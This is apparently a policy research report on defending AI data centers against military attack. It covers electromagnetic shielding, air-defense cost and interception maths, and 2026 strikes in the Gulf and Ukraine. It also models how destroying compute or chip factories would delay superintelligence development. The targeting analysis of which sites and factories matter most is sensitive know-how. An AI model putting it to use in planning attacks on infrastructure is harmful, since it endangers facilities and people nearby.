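The basic protection against E1 and HPM is a closed metal shell. An incoming wave drives currents in the metal, and these largely cancel the field inside. The shell works only if its openings are protected. Doors need metal seals, and air vents need metal grilles deep enough to block radio waves. Cables need surge protectors, which divert surges into the ground, and filters, which block frequencies the cable isn't supposed to carry. Optical fiber can carry data without conducting surges.

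The American military standard for fixed sites, MIL-STD-188-125-1, requires about 80 decibels of shielding over much of its frequency range. That weakens a field by a factor of 10,000, from 50,000 volts per meter outside to 5 inside. The standard is written for HEMP, so an owner worried about microwave weapons would also have to test the shielding at the frequencies those weapons use.

Civilian owners rarely adopt the military measures. According to George Baker, a specialist quoted in Power Magazine, no US regulation required HEMP protection for civilian infrastructure in 2019. Horton told EPRI Journal that the military measures were never designed for substations and were very expensive to use there. EPRI recommends cheaper ones, including shielded cables, better grounding, surge protectors and spare relays. CISA (2022), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, covers critical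 infrastructure other than energy utilities.

Reliable cost figures are scarce. Horton listed cost data among the things EPRI's substation trials still needed to provide. A common rule of thumb is that full shielding adds a few percent to the cost of a new building and considerably more to that of an existing one, though many of the people who quote it sell or campaign for such protection. At Abilene, 1% of the campus's total cost would be $312 million. Shielding the campus could cost less than a few percent of that total, because most of the money pays for chips rather than buildings, or more, because an AI campus needs so many openings for power and coolant.

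To keep running, a shielded data center would also need its power supply and outdoor cooling units to survive, and shielding the computers does not protect the grid's transformers from E3. The owner would be paying mainly to keep the chips usable until power and cooling returned.

### Would an attacker choose either weapon?

HEMP is a very poor weapon against a single campus. It requires a nuclear explosion, which the victim would probably treat as a nuclear attack. EPRI Journal estimates that one explosion can spread E1 over about three million square miles, roughly the area of the contiguous United States. The pulse would harm hospitals, water systems and perhaps neighboring countries as well as the data centers, and the attacker could lose some of its own satellites.

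The one advantage of a nuclear EMP attack over missiles with ordinary warheads is that it could affect many campuses at once. That might matter in a war that was already nuclear, but losing AI compute would then be a minor concern. The EMP Commission worried more about failing states and groups that the threat of retaliation might not deter. A threat to black out half a continent is also not very credible as the limited sabotage that MAIM relies on, because carrying it out could leave the attacker far worse off than slowly losing the AI race.

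An HPM weapon suits limited sabotage better. It causes no blast and should kill few people, and if the attacker wanted only a short interruption, it might not matter that the chips survived. But the weapon has to get close to its target. A missile that can carry a microwave source to a data center could usually carry explosives instead, and it would have to get past the same defenses either way. The results of an explosion are also easier to check. Satellite images showed the damaged roofs in the Gulf, whereas a hall of ruined servers can look normal from above.

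Most attackers would therefore choose explosives. A microwave weapon makes more sense for a government that badly wants to avoid casualties and can accept not knowing how much damage it has done. Even then, a cyberattack might achieve the same result without sending anything near the site. Iran, Russia and Ukraine, which were already at war and wanted visible damage, attacked data centers with ordinary drones and missiles in 2026.

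## Air and missile defense of a fixed site, and what it costs

Ordinary drones and missiles can badly damage a data center if they get past air defenses. Air defenses stopped most of those that Iran fired at the Gulf states in 2026, and most of Russia's drones over Ukraine, but the few that got through still closed data centers in both places.

### How a defense works

Air defense crews repeat the same steps for each incoming weapon. They detect an object with radar, cameras or microphones, then identify it to avoid shooting down an airliner or wasting a missile on a decoy. A commander assigns the target to one launcher or gun so that two crews don't fire at the same drone while another flies past. The crew fires, checks whether the target is still flying, and if it is, fires again if there is time.

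Defenders often have little time to react. The curve of the Earth can hide a low-flying weapon from a ground radar until it is about 40 kilometers away. A drone at 200 km/h covers that distance in 12 minutes, and a cruise missile at 900 km/h covers it in less than three. Radar can detect a ballistic missile from much farther away because it climbs high, but the missile covers the last 100 kilometers in about a minute. Crews therefore often fire two interceptors at a ballistic missile without waiting to see whether the first one hits.

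A site that faces drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles needs several defense systems. Guns, jamming, microwave weapons and small interceptor drones can stop slow drones, but most of them are useless against a ballistic missile. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), THAAD stops only ballistic missiles, at high altitude, while the newest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, and the Navy's SM-6 can also hit aircraft and cruise missiles. A Patriot can shoot down a drone too, but at great expense.

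A campus is also harder to protect than a bunker, which is small and has concrete that can withstand a near miss. The Abilene campus covers well over a square mile, and much of its equipment stands outdoors. Suppose a gun can hit drones up to 3 kilometers away. If the gun is next to a bunker, the crew has 54 seconds to stop a drone flying at 200 km/h. If it is at one edge of a campus 2 kilometers wide, it reaches only 1 kilometer past the opposite edge, so the crew has 18 seconds to stop a drone coming from that side. The owner would need several guns to cover every direction.

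Size matters less for Patriot, which can protect an area many kilometers across. The difficulty there is getting a Patriot battery at all.

### How many weapons get through

An incoming weapon that gets past the defense is called a leaker. Suppose an enemy sends *N* weapons, the defenders fire *k* interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a probability *p* of destroying its target. A weapon survives all *k* shots with probability (1−*p*)^*k*, so the expected number of leakers is

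*N*(1−*p*)^*k*

and the chance that none gets through is

(1−(1−*p*)^*k*)^*N*

The table gives the results for 50 drones and interceptors that work 90% of the time.

| Shots at each drone | Expected leakers | Chance that at least one gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | about 40% |
| 3 | 0.05 | about 5% |

Firing two interceptors at each of the 50 drones without waiting to see whether the first one hit would use 100 interceptors. With good sensors and a few extra minutes, crews could check the result of each first shot before firing again. They would then need only about 55 interceptors on average, because the first shots would down about 45 of the drones.

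Less reliable interceptors can stop as many drones if they are cheap enough to use in larger numbers. With *p* = 0.6, firing five shots at each drone lets 0.5 drones through on average, the same as firing two shots with *p* = 0.9.

The formula assumes that the shots are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Real defenses break this assumption, because a failed radar can make every crew that relies on it miss. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some shared fault disables the whole defense during the raid. With two shots at each drone, the expected number of drones that get through rises from 0.5 to about 3. The chance that at least one gets through rises only from 40% to 43%, but there is now a 5% chance that all 50 do.

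### What each shot costs

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one weapon, divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. The Shahed drone's price is uncertain. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) cites an estimate of as little as $35,000 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. DroneXL's *Ukraine Is Scaling Up Interceptor Drones* (2026) gives a range of $20,000 to $70,000.

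The defenses also vary in price. CSIS puts a PAC-3 MSE at $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal. Lockheed Martin (2025), the manufacturer, announced a contract that works out to about $5 million per missile, including related hardware. A missile for NASAMS, a medium-range system, costs slightly over $1 million. The Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, costs $2,000 to $2,500. The figures below for guns and lasers are rough orders of magnitude, and the gun figure depends mostly on whether the gun fires ordinary or programmable shells.

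| Defense | Price of one shot | Ratio against a $35,000 Shahed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $3.9 million | 111 |
| NASAMS missile | $1 million | 29 |
| Gun, one burst | hundreds of dollars to $20,000 | 0.01 to 0.6 |
| Interceptor drone | $2,500 | 0.07 |
| Laser | about $10 of energy | 0.0003 |

The table assumes that every shot hits. If interceptor drones hit 60% of the time, the defender uses 1.7 of them per Shahed on average, and the ratio rises to 0.12, which is still very good for the defender. Patriot's ratio is bad for the defender at any plausible Shahed price, ranging from 56 if a Shahed costs $70,000 to 195 if it costs $20,000.

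Prices per shot also leave out the cost of the equipment. If a laser system costs $20 million and shoots down 100 drones before it wears out, each drone shot down costs $200,000, and the ratio is about 6 instead of 0.0003. Guns have the same problem on a smaller scale. Lasers also work poorly in fog and dust, and have to stay on one target until it fails. Interceptor drones need radars and trained pilots, and the owner of one campus that may never come under attack can't spread those costs as widely as a country that faces hundreds of Shaheds a night.

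### The Gulf's interception rates

On March 1, 2026, the UAE reported intercepting 311 Iranian drones, while 21 hit civilian targets, according to Janes. The same day, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and put most of a cloud region out of service. The interception rate was 94%, and at that rate the chance of stopping all 332 drones was about one in a billion. Even a 99% rate would have let about three through.

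The UAE's totals up to March 10, which Aletihad reported, show similar performance over a longer period.

| Weapon | Detected | Intercepted | Fell in the sea | Fell inside the UAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drones | 1,475 | 1,385 | not given | 90 |
| Ballistic missiles | 262 | 241 | 19 | 2 |
| Cruise missiles | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Drones were the UAE's main problem, although they are individually the easiest of the three weapons to shoot down. Defenders stopped all but two of the 243 ballistic missiles that did not fall in the sea. The interception rate for drones was below average on some days. On March 10 alone, nine of 35 drones got through, so only 74% were stopped, according to Arab Times' *UAE Intercept 8 Ballistic Missiles, 26 Drones in Latest Attack* (2026).

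All these figures come from a government that wanted to look well defended, and it soon published less. By March 12 its statement gave only the number of weapons "repelled", as Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 10 ballistic missiles, 26 drones* (2026) shows. The new total of 278 ballistic missiles was 37 higher than the number intercepted two days earlier, though the UAE claimed only ten interceptions that day, so it probably includes every missile detected, even those that fell in the sea. By March 29 the UAE had "dealt with" 414 ballistic missiles and 1,914 drones, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم* (2026). Nobody can calculate a success rate from these totals, or from the Gulf Cooperation Council's claim in June, reported in Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*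 (2026), that its members had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones.

Military bases had some of the best protection in the region, and Iran hit them as well. *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases* (Turse 2026) reports that an attack on February 28 destroyed US Navy facilities in Bahrain and that missiles knocked out an American air operations center in Qatar. Two officials told Turse that the losses had fundamentally changed how American forces can operate there. *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park's July analysis for CSIS, accepts that the bases suffered extensive damage but says the attacks did not diminish American and allied operations. Both could be right, perhaps because an air force can move its planes and commanders elsewhere. A data center's owner can't move the chips in time, so an AI developer may need a better defense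 than an air force does.

### Ukraine's cheap interceptors

Ukraine faces far more drones than the Gulf did, and it could not have afforded to stop them with Patriots. Russia launched more than 6,000 missiles and drones in January 2026, according to a Ukrainian Defense Ministry adviser quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (2026). The adviser said interceptor drones costing up to $3,000 help Ukraine stop up to 90% of Shahed-type drones. One model, the P1-Sun, had brought down over 3,000 of them by late April.

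By March, interceptor drones accounted for a third of all aerial targets Ukraine destroyed, and in February they made more than 70% of the Shahed kills over Kyiv, Air Force Times reports. Guns, missiles and jamming accounted for most of the rest. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Better Late Than Never* (2026) notes that jamming is becoming less effective.

The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says that interceptor drones succeed in over 60% of their missions and that Ukraine made 100,000 of them in a year. If both figures are right, a year's output could destroy about 60,000 drones. Lockheed Martin built about 600 Patriot PAC-3 interceptors last year, and Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months, according to Just Security. The interceptor drone's greatest advantage over Patriot may therefore be production volume rather than price.

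Ukraine's record also shows the limits of a cheap defense. FPRI reports that less than 10% of Shaheds hit their targets, but even 5% of 6,000 weapons in a month would be 300 hits. Drones reached Kyiv's data centers in September, and no interceptor drone could have stopped the ballistic missile that destroyed Datagroup's site in October.

### Is a $4 million interceptor worth firing at a $35,000 drone?

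It can be, because the cost-exchange ratio leaves out what the defender is protecting. A crew deciding whether to fire should compare the interceptor's price with the damage it is likely to prevent. If an interceptor costs *c* and works with probability *p*, and the drone would otherwise have a probability *q* of causing a loss *V*, the shot is worth its price when

*c* < *p* × *q* × *V*

The price of the drone does not appear in this formula.

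A Patriot interceptor costs $3.9 million, about as much as four hours of downtime at a gigawatt AI campus. A week's outage would cost $151 million, so firing an interceptor that works 90% of the time is worthwhile if the drone has at least a 3% chance of causing such an outage. Identifying where each drone is going saves interceptors, because those heading for empty desert don't need to be shot down.

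This is a good reply as long as interceptors remain. The United States had 2,330 Patriot interceptors before the war with Iran and used 1,060 to 1,430 of them in the first 39 days, according to CSIS figures in Small Wars Journal. After fighting resumed in July, 759 to 827 Patriots and 234 to 278 of 452 THAAD interceptors remained (Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock*). If two are fired at each target, 800 Patriots are enough for 400 ballistic missiles, slightly fewer than the UAE alone had counted by March 29.

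In November, CSIS still estimated that the United States had used about two-thirds of its prewar Patriot stock, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026). CSIS judged U.S. munitions sufficient to fight Iran again but was very concerned about a war with China.

More money won't refill interceptor stocks quickly. The American military received only 172 new Patriot interceptors in fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). In July the government raised the maximum value of its production contract to $58.62 billion, which would buy about 15,000 interceptors at $3.9 million each. But Lockheed Martin (2026) does not expect to triple its production capacity until the end of 2030. CSIS estimates that restoring the Patriot and THAAD stocks will take a little over three years if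 the fighting doesn't use up more. Former Army chief of staff Randy George expected the shortage to last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* (2026).

Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026) cites a New York Times report that President Trump shelved plans to escalate against Iran partly because interceptor stocks were so low. When stocks are short, a Patriot fired at a drone won't be available for the next ballistic missile, which no cheap weapon can stop. A commander might then be right to let a drone hit a data center and save the interceptor for a missile aimed at a city.

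Cheaper interceptors help by leaving more Patriots for ballistic missiles. FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) argues that cheap weapons are not enough, and that armed services and allies also need to share data so that any sensor can direct any weapon. Sharing data would especially help with assigning weapons to targets, since a crew that knows a gun can reach a drone doesn't need to fire a Patriot at it.

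### Who would defend an American campus?

Private guards protect American data centers against intruders, but nobody routinely protects them against air attack. The Foreign Policy Research Institute calls the sites "perilously exposed" and wants the government to treat them as national defense assets. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) likewise argues that keeping compute running is now a national security priority. Bisnow, a property news site, says a barrage of ballistic missiles may be unlikely, but drones now make attacks far from any front line much easier. Ukraine has hit targets deep inside Russia partly with short-range drones it smuggled into the country.

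The government's most ambitious plan is Golden Dome, a missile shield for the whole United States that President Trump ordered in January 2025. It is meant to stop ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles, partly with interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbiting interceptors alone could cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years.

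A working Golden Dome would weaken the threat of hypersonic missile strikes on data centers, which MAIM partly relies on. If the United States could stop such missiles and China could not, American developers would have less reason to hold back, and China would have more reason to act before the system was finished. But a defense against long-range missiles would not stop small drones launched from a few kilometers away.

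Responsibility for drones is more divided. The Pentagon has a task force for countering them, but *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (Vincent, 2026) reported in August that the task force's leaders still saw "a ton of work to do" after a year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in September that the Pentagon was "hardening every installation on American soil" against sabotage and drones, according to Turse. He was talking about military bases, but most AI campuses belong to private companies.

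Those companies have few legal ways to defend themselves. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a federal crime. Communications law also forbids companies to jam a drone's radio link. Congress has exempted certain federal agencies, and in December 2025 it extended similar powers to trained state and local police, but not to private companies. A data center's owner can install sensors and call the police, but a drone launched 10 kilometers away would arrive in three minutes, probably before the police.

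These limits are reasonable because most drones near a data center belong to hobbyists, photographers or surveyors, and a company that shot one down could hit a neighbor's house or a passing plane. The government could station soldiers at the largest campuses instead, but troops and their weapons are military objectives, so an enemy would have a lawful target on the site.

### Companies that sell drone defense

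Several companies have started selling air defense to private owners. Impact Drones, a San Francisco start-up, offers interceptor drones that are stored in sealed containers at a data center or grid site and launch automatically when sensors detect a threat. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) describes two models, a four-rotor drone for slow, low-flying targets and a jet-powered one for faster and more distant targets. The company planned trial deliveries for the third quarter of 2026. The performance claims come from the company itself, which has no public combat record. Automatic launch would also make a mistaken identification more dangerous, because operators might not have time to correct it.

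An executive at Powerus, which sells drones, told Aviation Week in October that a US company had ordered a $20 million counter-drone system for its oil and gas facility in the Middle East (Aviation Week's *U.S. Commercial Firm Orders Drones To Defend Overseas Infrastructure* (2026)). A gigawatt AI campus would recover that cost if the system prevented a single day's outage.

A few such systems might have kept the drones away from Amazon's UAE sites in March, if the host government had allowed them and they worked as advertised. They would not have helped against the ballistic missiles that Iran said it fired at Bahrain in July. A private owner depends on governments for defense against those missiles, because governments control the Patriots and THAADs, and they also have cities and bases to protect.

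## Where American and Chinese AI compute stands, and what destroying it would achieve

An enemy would have to hit many sites to slow a whole country's AI development. The United States and China together have about four-fifths of the world's AI compute, and the United States has roughly seven times as much as China.

### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This second figure counts compute by owner rather than location and excludes smuggled chips.

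Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute into China by the end of 2025, but the true number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. The middle estimate is roughly a third of the compute China had, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because China publishes so little about them.

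According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The world total was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it has grown at the same rate since then, and new chips take three months to install, about 40 million H100-equivalents are now running. The five largest sites, all American, have about 11% of that.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of 40 million |
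| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 2.8% |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 2.5% |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 2.0% |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 1.9% |
| Pryor, Oklahoma | Google | 637,000 | 1.6% |

If the United States has 72% of the world's compute, these five sites have about 15% of the American total. The rest is much more scattered. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites it tracked in September held 44% of world compute. Some of those sites are outside the United States, but even if all 86 were American, they would have only about 61% of American compute.

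But compute is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the compute at the largest single site doubles every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. World compute grows more slowly, so the largest site's share of it rises by about a third each year. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's planned campus in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW of computing hardware in 2028, more than twice what the biggest site has today.

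### Virginia, Texas and the Midwest

The United States has 5,427 data centers, according to the AI institute Stanford HAI (2026). The densest cluster is in Northern Virginia, outside Washington, where cloud companies built near one another, major internet exchanges and government customers. Most of these are ordinary cloud sites rather than AI campuses.

AI developers care more about power and land than about being near their users, so they have built elsewhere. Of the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, 14 are in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Many are close to big power plants or transmission lines.

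A whole cluster of data centers can fail even if an attacker damages only one part of it. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, which took some 1,500 MW of demand off the grid. Spreading campuses over several states reduces this danger, but distant campuses can still share a regional grid. Those in Ohio, Northern Virginia and New Carlisle all do, while most of Texas has its own.

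### China's eight hubs

China's government has tried to steer data centers inland. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, which began in 2022, designates eight national hubs. Three are in the rich coastal regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, and a fourth covers the inland cities of Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, which have cheap land and electricity. Planners wanted the western hubs to handle work that can tolerate a short delay, such as storage and AI training, while the eastern hubs served nearby users.

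Hanso (2025) reports that the program aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations per second, in 2025. China had 633 large data centers in 2023. Both figures include ordinary processors, so they are poor measures of AI computing capacity.

A Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing hardware. That is 7% of Colossus 2's compute and 18% of its power. Horinger has cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent so far, compared with about $31,000 at Abilene. Chinese developers therefore have to build and power far more equipment to get the same compute, and would pay more to replace it.

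If all of China's compute had been in sites the size of Horinger, about 22 sites would have held 90% of it at the end of 2025. The United States might therefore have fewer targets to hit than China would, but it would have more trouble finding them, because buyers of smuggled chips have strong reasons to hide where the chips are.

### Which regions an enemy can reach

The data centers hit so far were all within easy range of an enemy's weapons. Most American ones are not.

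| Region | Distance from the likeliest enemy's territory or bases | Weapons able to reach it | Nuclear weapons of its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gulf states | from under 300 km | Drones, cruise and ballistic missiles | No |
| Western Russia | hundreds of km | Drones, some missiles | Yes |
| Taiwan | under 200 km | Drones, cruise and ballistic missiles | No |
| Eastern China | about 800 to 1,500 km | Cruise missiles, bombers | Yes |
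| Western China | about 1,400 to 2,500 km | Long-range cruise missiles, bombers | Yes |
| Continental United States | over 10,000 km for most sites | Intercontinental missiles, submarines | Yes |

The distances for China are measured from American bases in Japan and South Korea. Ships, submarines and aircraft can fire from closer if they survive China's defenses. Moving compute west gives those defenses more time to respond but doesn't put the data centers out of range.

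China has no comparable bases near the United States. The Pentagon estimates that one of China's newest missiles has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, enough to reach Alaska and Hawaii but not Texas, Ohio or Virginia. An intercontinental missile could reach any of these states, but the United States could not determine by radar whether it carried a nuclear warhead. Dozens of such missiles approaching at once would look like the start of a nuclear war.

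Nuclear weapons don't automatically protect data centers. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and Ukraine still hit Yandex three times in four days. But Russia had already invaded Ukraine, and losing a few cloud sites didn't threaten the Russian state. An attack on dozens of campuses in the United States or China would be far more dangerous for the attacker, especially if the victim thought it was about to lose its ability to respond.

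American analysts have also considered stopping Chinese AI by force. In 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the US government to study what it could feasibly do to keep China from being first to AGI, meaning AI about as capable as humans across most kinds of intellectual work. The options it listed included diplomacy, espionage and cyber operations as well as military force. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, makes this request for a study sound like a plan for an attack.

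### Ukraine's drone operation of June 2025

Distance protects a site only against weapons launched from far away. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in trucks and launched from near the bases. One base was more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine, farther than any Ukrainian missile could have flown.

Ukraine said it used 117 drones against five bases and hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of those. By either count, cheap drones destroyed long-range bombers that Russia can no longer build.

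An AI campus would be harder to destroy than a parked bomber, which is thin-skinned and may be full of fuel. Ukraine spent about 18 months preparing its drone attack on five sites. With the same number of drones per site, an attack on 60 sites would take about 1,400 drones, and the police would have many more chances to discover it.

The operation is therefore good evidence that a determined enemy could damage a handful of American campuses without long-range missiles. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could knock out most of a country's compute that way, particularly since guards everywhere would be on alert after the first attack.

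### A model of strikes on compute

A 2026 computer model estimates how much a country's development of superintelligence would be delayed if an enemy destroyed a given share of its compute.

The model sets a target in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a better algorithm halves the calculations needed for the same result, effective compute doubles. Software improves faster when developers have more compute for experiments. The growth of physical compute comes from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), and its distribution among sites comes from Epoch AI's data. China's share of world compute starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, because the author expects the United States to close off some imports, smuggling and remote access.

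The author then compared three levels of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Either 50% to 90% of existing compute, or the chip supply chain | Little delay from hitting data centers; almost ten times as much, at its peak, from hitting chip factories early |
| Medium | Both together | Not a much longer peak delay, but late attacks remain useful |
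| Maximal | 90% of compute and the factories, then 90% of new compute every month | The longest delays |

The delays range from roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario. Even the shorter delays require strikes on several dozen targets, each of which might contain several buildings that the attacker would have to hit separately.

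The victim can also make up for much of the damage by pooling its surviving compute. In the model, the government gives 90% of it to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This almost cancels out the effect of a medium attack. If the attacker has hit only the factories, the leading developer can have more compute for research than it would have had in peacetime, so the attack may speed up its work.

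For example, suppose the leading developer uses 15% of the country's compute and devotes 37% of that to serving customers, the model's starting figure. That leaves a little over 9% of national compute for its research. If an attack destroys nine-tenths of the country's compute, and the developer gets 90% of what remains and uses it all for research, its research has 9% of the original total, almost as much as before.

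### Why the losses wash out

The delays are short partly because of pooling, and partly because most of the compute a country will have in a few years hasn't been built yet, so an attack now can't destroy it.

Set the stock of compute at the time of the attack to 1 and suppose it would have grown by a factor of *g* each year. If the attacker destroys a fraction *d* of the existing stock but new chips keep arriving on schedule, the stock after *t* years is

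*g*^*t* − *d*

Compute returns to its old level after *t* years, when *g*^*t* = 1 + *d*, where *g* is the annual growth factor and *d* is the fraction destroyed. If compute doubles every year and 90% is destroyed, 2^*t* = 1.9, so *t* is 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

The country is still behind where it would have been, but the lag shrinks quickly because the 0.9 units it lost become a smaller part of a growing total. After one year it has 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 units of compute, a level it would otherwise have reached about 10 months earlier. After three years it has 7.1 units instead of 8, and the lag is down to two months.

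Growth matters a great deal to this result.

| Yearly growth in compute | Old level returns after | Lag after one year | Lag after three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 8 months | 6 months | under 1 month |
| 2 times | 11 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| 1.4 times | 23 months | 37 months | 14 months |

The table shows the lag in compute available at a given moment. A developer also permanently loses the work that the destroyed chips would have done. If progress depends on all the computing done so far, the lag with yearly doubling peaks roughly a year and a half after the attack, at about seven months, and then shrinks more slowly than in the table.

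### Chip factories as a bottleneck

The calculation assumes that the attacker leaves the chip factories alone and that the victim keeps building. The first assumption is easier for an attacker to break. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips in AI data centers, according to Stanford HAI. Fewer than about ten plants in the world make the most advanced AI chips or join them to their memory.

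Suppose an attack destroys 90% of a country's compute and also stops chip production for three years, after which production resumes at its old rate and grows as before. The country would then take almost four years to regain its old level of compute, instead of 11 months. It would also always remain at least three years behind where it would have been without the attack, because the growth of its chip production was delayed by that long.

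Taiwan is also much easier for China to reach than Texas is. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona too, but far fewer than in Taiwan. A blockade might stop Taiwan's exports without a strike on the factories. Damaged plants would be hard to repair because their machines come from a few specialized suppliers with long order backlogs.

Attacking the factories works best early. Once a developer has installed nearly all the compute it needs for superintelligence, destroying them does little, because better software can make up the last few percent. But early on, governments have the least evidence that superintelligence is near and the least reason to risk a war over it.

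China would also hurt itself. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor supply shock as America's. China's AI developers depend heavily on foreign chips, smuggled or not, many of which come from the same Taiwanese factories.

### Testing the model's assumptions

The growth forecast has held up well. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow about 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At the current rate of 2.5 times a year, the 40 million running now would reach 100 million at almost exactly that date.

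Growth may not continue at this pace. It was about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI has found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024. Those signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips. Another Epoch AI analysis assumes that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds a year to the time needed for the next expansion. If so, recovery from an attack in 2030 could be closer to the bottom row of the growth table than the top.

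The model's most doubtful assumption is that building continues on schedule. Investors and insurers would be reluctant to back new campuses while an enemy was destroying old ones, as the model's author concedes, so the government might have to pay instead. Much of the planned growth is also at existing sites, so destroying one would take away some of the capacity planned for new chips as well as the chips already there. New Carlisle, for example, is due to almost double in size by 2028. The owners of dozens of wrecked campuses would also compete for scarce transformers and turbines.

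The assumption is even weaker for China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes, Epoch AI estimates that its 2028 output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. A war with the United States would presumably cut off most imports, so China could take years to replace losses that American developers would replace in one year.

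Better software could shorten the delay. Suppose algorithms triple the usefulness of each chip every year while the number of chips doubles. If an attack destroys 90% of the chips and software progress continues as before, the lag in effective compute after one year is about four months instead of ten. But developers would have fewer chips for experiments, which could slow software progress. If algorithms improved 1.7-fold that year instead of threefold, the lag would be almost eight months. The model allows for this effect, but nobody knows how strong it is, since no leading developer has ever lost most of its compute.

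The estimate of 86 targets may be too low. A few dozen sites could hold about half of American compute, but Epoch AI's figures suggest that 90% is spread across many more than 86. The author expects compute to become more concentrated by the time anyone has a reason to attack, which would reduce the number of targets.

Pooling the surviving chips looks feasible at present, partly because few owners would have to agree. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, and that others besides the top developers use a lot of it. The surviving chips would be of different makes and scattered over many small sites, which would seriously hinder one huge training run but only slightly hinder thousands of separate experiments.

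Pooling will help less if the top developers take a much larger share of compute within a few years, as Epoch AI thinks they may. If the leading developer in the earlier example already used 40% of national compute, the attack would cut its research compute from about 25% of the pre-attack national total to 9%, a loss of almost two-thirds.

### Could a short delay be decisive?

A delay of ten months might be enough if the race is close, though it sounds small next to the damage a war would do. Dan Hendrycks, whose MAIM proposal relies on sabotage, expects the decisive phase to be short. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, he says that thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research would probably need months to reach superintelligence, and that rivals could notice and disrupt the process. An attacker would only need to interrupt one such effort, then bargain or catch up before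 the next.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a case in which a country that breaks away from its rivals gains a decisive lead after 12 months of full-speed progress. On that assumption, a ten-month delay equals most of the time needed to gain that lead. The paper also finds that rivals have less time to respond as compute grows, so a country that waits for better evidence may respond too late.

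The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years. A strike that set American developers back a year could erase much of that lead.

Destroying American compute would put China ahead only briefly, though. If China destroyed 90% of it without suffering any damage itself, the United States would have about 7% of the world's pre-attack compute and China 10%. If both countries' compute had been on track to double every year and American construction continued, the United States would be ahead again in a little over three weeks. To stay ahead, China would need to hit the factories or keep attacking new campuses, and either would be a much larger war.

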